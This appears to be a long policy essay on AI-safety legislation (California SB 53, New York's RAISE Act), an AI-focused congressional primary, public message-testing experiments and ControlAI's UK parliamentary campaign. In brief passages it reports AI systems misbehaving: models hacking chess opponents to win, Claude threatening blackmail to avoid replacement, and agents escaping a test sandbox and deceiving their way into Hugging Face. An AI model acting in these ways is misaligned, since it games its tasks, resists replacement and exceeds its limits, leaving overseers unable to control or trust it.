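The charge of regulatory capture became prominent after SB 53 passed, when David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. The charge fits the record poorly if it means that large companies wrote the rules to crush small ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), and SB 53 puts its main duties only on companies with high revenue. The concessions in SB 53 are better evidence of another kind of capture, in which companies weaken a law until it requires little more than they already do.

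### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom explained his veto in a letter to the state senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main objection was that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The drug-discovery program that listed 40,000 toxins on an ordinary laptop supports this objection.

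He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not a company was using it in a high-risk setting, such as one involving critical decisions or sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous month, which addressed "specific, known risks".

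SB 53 does not meet the main objection in Newsom's 2024 veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, still does not consider the setting in which a company uses its model, and adds a revenue test unrelated to risk. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts with Li as one of its three leaders. In their June 2025 report, the experts cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The trade groups quoted that passage in their letter against SB 53, but Newsom signed the bill anyway. The law requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, which partly meets his wish for adaptable rules. But if size had been the decisive problem in 2024, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too.

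Newsom's complaint about strict standards fits the outcome better, because SB 53 has few of them. A company can release any model as long as it publishes the required documents and reports certain incidents. Newsom therefore had less reason to fear that the law would drive away an industry he was proud of. His veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

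The expert report probably helped as well. It let Newsom sign a bill based on advice that he had commissioned and that Li, who had opposed SB 1047, had helped write. The experts recommended transparency and compared AI companies with tobacco companies that had concealed what they knew about cancer. They also stressed independent evaluation, but the legislature dropped the audits. A transparency frame may have made the bill easier to defend, but "transparency" also accurately described what remained after the stronger duties were removed. The Californian bills therefore don't show how much of the effect came from the word and how much from the missing duties.

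New evidence of danger had emerged by 2025. The committee described tests in which AI models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and indicated that it would blackmail him. Such results may explain why lawmakers were willing to write loss of control into the law. They are less likely to explain Newsom's change of mind, since in 2024 he had already accepted the need for action but objected to the method.

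Company positions changed too, but largely because the legislation had changed. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only cautious support. A year later it backed SB 53, praising its disclosure rules and criticising the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the earlier bill. The committee's list of registered opponents of SB 53 included several trade associations but not Google, Meta or OpenAI. Companies can leave public opposition to their trade associations, so this is weak evidence that the three had dropped their objections. The state senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

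### Hochul's amendments to the RAISE Act

New York's experience partly tests these explanations. The RAISE Act reached Governor Hochul in 2025 with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and penalties of up to $30 million. But MultiState, which tracks state legislation, described it as primarily a transparency bill, since most of its duties concerned publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Hochul did not accept the bill as it stood, which suggests that the transparency frame was not enough to win her approval.

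Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that New York's governor signed the original bill only after lawmakers agreed to change it, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. The evidence of danger had little time to change between the legislature's vote and the governor's decision, but the duties changed a great deal. This supports the view that weaker duties mattered more than a better frame.

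Hochul may have asked for many of the amendments simply to match California's rules, so they aren't conclusive evidence that she thought the original bill too strict. Companies would find it easier to obey one set of definitions, and California's text became available only after New York's legislature had voted.

New York's lawmakers kept some of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, and the largest developers will fund the office. It can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

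### Alex Bores's campaign for Congress

Alex Bores, the computer scientist who sponsored RAISE in New York's lower house, made AI safety central to his 2026 campaign for the US Congress. He wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and plans for an emergency shutdown. In April he also proposed taxing AI to fund direct payments to workers it displaced. He was seeking the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district where the party's nominee was almost certain to win.

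Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The network's funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bores was the only candidate it had opposed, and it had spent more on this race than on any other. Transformer compared the strategy with that of Fairshake, a political committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 as a warning to other politicians. But groups that favour AI regulation spent well over twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

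In its advertisements, the network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and for accepting donations from its employees. It also criticised his support from rival political committees. An industry group was warning left-leaning voters that a candidate was too close to the technology industry, perhaps because it doubted that they would turn against him for wanting to regulate AI.

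Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 35 percent of the vote to about 39 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"*.

The result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher had worked for both Hochul and Jerrold Nadler, who was giving up the seat after 34 years, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting his campaign, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He promised to protect children, jobs and the environment, so he too could use an everyday-harms frame.

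Bores's primary shows that a legislator can become a target by sponsoring a frontier AI law, and that advocates of regulation can now outspend the industry in a single district. It doesn't show that the industry's money decided the result. Some observers thought the attacks had made Bores better known, and there is no way to know how he would have done without them. It is harder to tell whether the attacks frightened other legislators, because politicians who decide not to sponsor a bill rarely say why.

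## Which messages move the public and lawmakers in experiments?

Alex Bores's defeat cannot show whether voters liked his message, because too many other things affected the result. Experiments reduce this problem by showing different messages to similar groups and comparing their responses. But some researchers measured only whether people agreed with a statement or policy when asked, while others measured salience or actions such as signing a petition.

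### Wide agreement, low salience

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features to estimate how much each one affected respondents' choices.

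People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56 percent versus 44). The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety held for proposals about AI at work, in policing and in war, and left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ. China was the only country where the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

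The preference was strongest among people who considered AI risky and unpredictable and expected it to affect them personally. The survey did not change how anybody felt about AI, so it can't establish whether making AI feel personal would increase support for safety rules. The proposals were also hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by choosing one.

Many people will also agree that AI might cause extinction if a pollster raises the subject, but far fewer raise it themselves. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked Britons to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. An estimated 9 percent named AI, about as many as named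 natural disasters. The most common answers were climate change, at 58 percent, and nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, at 42 percent.

People also express concern about AI's everyday harms while ranking AI below other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Yet respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many people seem to worry about AI mainly as one more thing that could make their work or family life less secure.

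Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches as a rough measure of salience. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that his death drew more attention to regulation than two years of warnings from scientists. But searches may reflect only brief interest, and the researchers cautioned that search data are volatile.

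### Has concern about loss of control changed?

Advocates disagree about whether public concern about losing control of AI has fallen. Some say it nearly halved in two years, from 67 to 36 percent, citing the Seismic survey. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the same survey and a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60 percent.

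The two claims cannot both be true of the same question. They probably rest on different questions, since far more people will say that something concerns them than will pick it as one of their main worries. The Seismic researchers are the more reliable source on their own organisation's data, so the best reading is that concern was roughly steady until mid-2025. That is still uncertain, because they compared several polls rather than tracking one question over time. They also acknowledged that some other polls had found falling concern about AI's harms in general.

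The steadier figures suggest that years of warnings about extinction had little effect on how many people worry. The more dramatic claim, if true, would suggest that the warnings had made people less worried. All of these polls predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents caused several widely reported security incidents.

### Eighteen messages in competition

Seismic tested messages on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They recruited 1,063 Americans through online panels and weighted the answers by age, education, 2024 presidential vote and other characteristics. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing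 a petition or contacting a representative.

This technique is called maximum difference scaling. Its advantage is that people have to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call every message important. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows.

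| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

The scores add up to zero because anyone who picks a best message also picks a worst one. They therefore compare the messages but don't measure whether any of them would persuade someone who would otherwise do nothing. If all ten people found the extinction message moving, but slightly less so than the other three, all ten would pick it as worst and it would score −1.

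In the real test, messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so exact wording matters less for an advocate who uses that theme. Messages about weapons did modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

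Each theme was tested with only three messages, so one bad message could lower a theme's average a lot. A message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people chose the theme as best about as often as worst. Three different messages about extinction might also have done better, but that theme did poorly in nearly every group, so wording is unlikely to be the whole problem.

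Trippenbach and colleagues suggested three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things they cannot relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledged that they had inferred these reasons from studies of other subjects. The ranking fits all three explanations, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many participants thought extinction unlikely.

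They also looked for groups that might be easier to mobilise. Using the five-country survey, they sorted respondents into 20 segments by attitude and recommended two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily but fear for their jobs, and protest more than most people. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and more affluent, vote regularly and sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, and more than half were concerned about AI making decisions in war. An advocate may care more about these two groups than about the average American, but that survey was separate from the message test, so it doesn't show which of the 18 messages would move them.

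### Why a British test produced a different ranking

Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements, wanted to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their willingness to join a campaign. The lab planned to divide participants into eight groups, show them different AI harms, and see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign group.

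The British trial, reported in March 2026, included 3,467 adults. The researchers registered their plans in advance, assigned participants at random and measured their willingness to act after they had read about AI harms. According to published summaries, environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

| | Seismic, October 2025 | Social Change Lab, March 2026 |
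|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| Task | Choose the most and least motivating of four short messages | Read about AI harms, then report willingness to act |
| Environmental harms | Not among the six themes | First |
| Jobs | First | 58 out of 100 |
| Extinction | Last | Last |

Much of the difference between the rankings comes from which themes the researchers tested. Seismic left out the environment, the winning theme in the British test, so jobs could come first without having to beat it. The tasks also differed. A short message about losing one's job is alarming, but someone who reads for longer may wonder what a petition could do about it. Seismic's focus groups support this explanation, because participants cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. A planned data centre, by contrast, gives people a specific decision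 to oppose, as local campaigners have found.

Britons are worried about AI's effect on work, despite the middling score for jobs. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten said they were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. The British public may be more worried about jobs than willing to campaign about them. National differences could also play a part, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the different methods.

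The researchers appear to have scaled the index so that the leading harm would score 100, since the top score is exactly that. A score of 14 for extinction therefore doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act to prevent it, or that the environmental text was seven times as persuasive. If most participants were willing to do something about every harm, small differences in their answers could produce a wide spread on the index.

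More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. This is better evidence of action than a promise to sign, though signing takes little effort. Finding out which harm worked best would require comparing signing rates between groups. If the final trial kept the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be chance.

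A different issue came first when the trial measured whether people saw AI as a threat. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons most likely to have this effect. People can find military robots terrifying and still see no way to influence an army, so choosing the most frightening message could mean passing over the one that gets the most signatures.

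### Where misuse fits

Neither ranking tests the crime-control frame well. Seismic's messages on weapons of mass destruction come closest, since people worry about terrorists using AI to make such weapons, but these messages also fit the security frame, which may explain why they appealed most to Trump voters and older people. Seismic's themes did not include fraud, hacking or fake sexual images, the crimes that legislators have found easiest to act on.

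Such crimes may move the public when they are in the news. During the week when the Grok scandal drew the most attention, anger about child safety rose in the written answers to Social Change Lab's survey. Running the survey a few days earlier or later might therefore have changed the ranking. The overwhelming votes for laws against fake sexual images are stronger evidence for the frame than anything in these two tests, but they are evidence about politicians rather than the public.

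### What a real incident added

Extinction came last in both rankings, but neither test included an example of AI escaping control. Nuclear war is also a remote and terrible danger, yet *The Day After*, a television film about it, affected American opinion in 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues explained the film's effect by noting that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a real incident might make loss of control easier to take seriously.

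The opinion research firm Engagious tested messages in two rounds in July and August 2026. The full extent of such an incident came to light between the rounds. Engagious played scripts to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show researchers which sentences appeal to them and which put them off.

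The July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the August script, the researchers replaced these warnings with a real case. OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and used deception to hack into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This time, participants found catastrophic risks plausible, and many were horrified.

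Engagious called the effect sizeable but published no effect sizes, so readers cannot compare it with the effects in other studies. The firm also made other changes between July and August. It dropped the argument that AI makes people stupid, because AI users did not think this was happening to them, and instead argued that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. A stronger test would have given the two scripts to randomly chosen groups in the same week.

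The August script began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then described the Hugging Face incident. Next came future catastrophes, including people using AI to do great harm or to control others, and AI acting by itself. The script ended with proposed laws. Engagious recommended this order because it starts with problems the audience already believes in. The firm did not test the same material in a different order, so the incident alone might have been just as persuasive.

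In July, participants supported all six specific policy proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe, at a time when conservatives still found the argument for it unconvincing. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting by AI companies and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

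This gives advocates who only need people to agree with a bill a reason to describe what it does and leave out extinction. The dial tests are less useful to advocates who want voters to care enough to contact a legislator, because the tests did not measure that. Salience was low even in August, when most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident until the researchers described it.

Engagious also tested an opposing message, a script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of its claims. Concern about China was harder to overcome, especially among conservative men who feared that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did. Most of these men still supported a binding international agreement.

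Events can also prompt action outside a focus group. PauseAI's chief executive said that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in a later week, when a researcher left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These volunteers are a tiny and unusually motivated part of the public, so news about loss of control can recruit activists even if messages about extinction leave most people unmoved.

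### Making a distant danger feel personal

When no real incident illustrates a danger, advocates could instead help people imagine how a future harm would affect their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this approach on two subjects other than AI risk. Its system asks participants about their circumstances, invents a personal scenario and suggests phrases as they write the story. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

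The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. Those who used the system on the main subject imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to research training. The second experiment had 894 participants and concerned a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In both experiments, writing a personal story made the danger feel closer than reading the expert's story did. The difference was about 0.37 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 64th percentile.

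The effects on policy attitudes were less consistent. On science funding, the personal story beat the expert's story by only 0.16 standard deviations, and did not clearly beat writing about an unrelated subject. On satellite security, it beat the expert's story by 0.54 standard deviations and the unrelated writing by 0.67. People who knew little about a subject generally changed more than people who knew it well.

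The difference between the topics has several possible causes. Science funding may divide Americans more, leaving fewer of them open to persuasion. The researchers had also changed the policy questions between the experiments, partly to leave more room for attitudes to rise. And the expert's story about science, which described a girl cured of cancer, made a different argument from the story about a delayed appointment.

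The results partly support Seismic's view that personal relevance matters, but also suggest it may not be enough. A parent might easily imagine an AI system disrupting a child's school and still have no opinion about compulsory audits. The experiments did not measure whether anyone signed or joined anything, and few campaigns can persuade voters to spend six minutes writing a story.

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 is weaker evidence that people unfamiliar with a danger are easier to persuade. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.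 Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 percent.

That increase looks larger than it was because people chose from broad ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and a few changed answers could move the median into the next range. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten who called themselves experts did.

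These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and 93 percent already thought the risk should be a global priority. About half of the audience of 180 did not complete both surveys. There was no comparison group, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the speaker. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The survey shows that a long conversation can change some interested people's estimates, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a leaflet or television advertisement.

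### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the loss-of-control frame argue that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. If this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, is true, the frame has a serious drawback, because even an unsuccessful campaign about extinction could weaken support for laws on everyday harms.

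*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were evenly split between British and American. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

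In the first experiment, reading stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The effect was nearly the same in the third experiment. Participants still considered present harms more likely than extinction, whichever stories they read.

The evidence on whether extinction messages distract people from present harms is more mixed. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics would predict. But the researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four would be expected to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact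 of present harms slightly higher, but the difference was well within the range of chance. In the first experiment, stories about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms.

On this evidence, advocates who talk about extinction probably don't make the public care less about other harms. But the finding only covers ratings people gave shortly after reading a few headlines, and people can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. Parliamentary committees and newspaper editors do have to choose, because they have limited time and space. Other harms can therefore drop off the agenda even if the public still worries about them. For example, ministers decided to exclude bias from the work of Britain's institute, and they did not need the public to lose interest in it first.

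The experiments also cast some doubt on the opposite hope, that frightening people about extinction will make them much more worried about all of AI's harms. Any such effect was small in the first experiment and did not hold up in the third after correction. To test the critics' larger claim, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, or study which other issues legislators and journalists drop when they take up extinction.

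### Emails to American state legislators

Lawmakers rarely take part in experiments, which makes *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) unusually valuable. Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described only the think tank's background. The researchers recorded whether anyone in each office clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

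The researchers also used the campaign to compare an economic story about competition between the United States and China with an ethical story about a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error. These stories correspond roughly to the security frame and the everyday-harms frame.

Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and stories increased it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, for example, 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. Stories did only slightly better than expert information, so the result does not justify replacing a policy brief with an anecdote.

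The ethical frame did as well as the economic one, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party. At least for getting an email opened and read, a story about a wrongful arrest worked as well as talk of China or economic growth, which advocates often assume they need to interest conservative legislators.

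Offices in more professional legislatures, which tend to have more staff, responded more to both stories and expertise, as did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. An advocate with little time might therefore do better to approach a well-staffed legislature that is new to AI policy than one where AI bills are already common.

Unlike message tests on the public, the experiment measured how legislators or their staff acted. But a click takes a second and may come from a staff member, whereas a legislator who supports a bill can lose donors. The experiment also did not test warnings about extinction, which advocates have since presented to British parliamentarians in face-to-face briefings.

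The result is also limited because it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before an industry network was spending millions of dollars against the sponsors of AI laws. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, later examined what triggers partisanship in AI policymaking, which had at first appeared bipartisan. A Republican office that was interested in reading about a wrongful arrest in 2021 might now check which party's bill the email supports before clicking.

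## What happens when advocates speak first of extinction and loss of control?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 1,000 people from industry and science signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

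No leading company paused, and Musk founded the AI company xAI the same year. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. Both could sympathise with the letter and keep building because their support depended on others acting too.

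In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that was much easier to sign. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it contained no specific demands, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman could sign it with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Within six months President Biden had signed his executive order, and Britain had held a summit on AI safety and founded its institute. The statement probably helped, but ChatGPT had already made AI a pressing subject for both governments.

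The Future of Life Institute made a firmer demand in October 2025. Its new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The ban would have no end date, but companies could keep selling their existing products. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the pause letter and the superintelligence statement in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. Neither the letter nor the statement had called for such a halt.

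### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI, the London group that had earlier campaigned against deepfakes, wanted politicians to commit themselves publicly. In December 2024 its staff began writing to British parliamentarians they had never met to offer briefings on the risk of extinction. At the end of a briefing they asked the politician to sign a short statement, and they later encouraged those who supported it to speak publicly or take action in Parliament.

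By early 2026, ControlAI was reporting 112 supporters and more than 150 lawmakers briefed. Two members of Torchbearer Community, one of whom writes as lgonza, later wrote a fuller assessment. They counted 125 supporters by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. The assessment is not independent, because Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The assessors disclosed all this and invited criticism.

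About 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign agreed to do so after a briefing. The campaign's 125 supporters equal about three-quarters of the 160 politicians briefed, but some signed by email or before their meeting began, including an estimated five to ten who did so after constituents wrote to them. Persuading nearly half of the undecided is a good result for a team of about three people with no contacts in Parliament. However, politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

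The assessors called ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest in recent British political history. They compared it with eight others, including Zero Hour, which had won 246 parliamentary supporters for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years. That is 45 a year, against about 94 for ControlAI. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the other 93 sit in the House of Lords. Each campaign recruited about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, signed up 87 MPs in roughly a year. It had a sympathetic press and a public that already wanted a referendum, whereas few MPs had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started.

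### What the politicians signed, and what they did next

In its statement, ControlAI first says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders consider preventing extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

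The campaign therefore combines the loss-of-control frame with the security frame. Its statement attributes the concern about human extinction to experts, so the politicians who sign it do not have to predict extinction themselves. The claim they make in their own name is about security, and they ask for a remedy the government had already promised. ControlAI itself wants an international prohibition on superintelligence, which is a much larger demand.

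Some supporters went further than signing, and in January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one about extinction risk and one about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The debates put the subject on the parliamentary record, but the Lords debate several subjects on a normal day and ministers do not have to act on any of them. One sceptic looked up what five of the MPs who had signed were saying about AI and found that only one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the sceptic found either nothing or comments about deepfakes, Grok and data centres. The sample is small, but it suggests that an MP can sign while paying the issue very little attention.

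The same sceptic pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion that February on the dangers of AI chatbots, especially to children, almost as many as the 35 or so who then supported ControlAI's statement. The comparison makes it harder to treat the number of MPs backing the statement as proof that they had come to see extinction as a priority. It doesn't show that the two causes had equally firm support, because signing such a motion commits an MP to little.

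The most substantial result was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026 with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. An emergency means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

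The power in Sobel's amendment requires neither an attacker nor a misaligned system, so it covers both misuse and loss of control. But it is again a security measure, attached to a cybersecurity bill. It would help the state respond to a dangerous system but would not stop anyone from building one. When the assessment appeared, the Commons had not yet considered the amendment. ControlAI had gone from a cold email to a draft legal power in 15 months, but it had not yet changed the law.

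Official records list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The assessors acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because ControlAI focused on ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. But the British government controls most of the legislative timetable, so 125 supporters outside government may matter less than a few ministers.

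### The argument over candour

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, regards the campaign as proof that other advocates have been too timid. Policy specialists had told him that politicians could not listen to talk of extinction, and some had advised him to concentrate on current issues. He argues that these specialists avoided the subject because it made them uncomfortable, and called this political realism. In his experience, persuading politicians is the easiest step, since they don't want to die either. It is harder to get their attention and explain a danger that most have never heard anyone describe.

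Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, has also urged advocates to state the danger plainly. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who mentions extinction apologetically, after a list of more respectable worries, suggests that the belief is embarrassing.

Another reason ControlAI avoids other subjects is that it thinks only people who understand the danger of extinction will keep pressing for a full ban on superintelligence. The group expects governments to look for half-measures, because stopping superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages. It thinks people who vaguely dislike AI will accept those half-measures.

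Alfour also considers candour a matter of honesty. If an advocate believes that AI could kill everyone but talks to ministers only about fraud, the ministers don't know what the advocate really wants. One critic accused ControlAI itself of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. The group's defenders rejected the charge and pointed to its published arguments about fraud and sexual abuse. But an advocate who had talked about extinction from the start would not have faced that suspicion.

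The British campaign disproves the simplest objection, that politicians will refuse to listen, but it doesn't establish Alfour's larger claim that candour works better than the alternatives. California's SB 53 requires companies to report on loss of control, and Britain's institute spends millions of pounds studying it. Both came about without a campaign that led with extinction, though neither would stop a company from building superintelligence. We also can't tell from the number of signatures why other advocates chose different subjects. Some avoid mentioning extinction out of embarrassment, but others think misuse is more urgent or expect a narrower law to do more good.

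Critics of ControlAI also distinguish between giving a signature, which carries no risk for a politician, and voting for a ban, which would cost companies a great deal of money. A short briefing may be enough to get a signature, but a politician who votes for a ban will face lobbyists, worried investors and questions about China, so persuasion may be the hardest step after all. ControlAI has put its chance of achieving an international ban at about 10 percent with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30 percent with $500 million.

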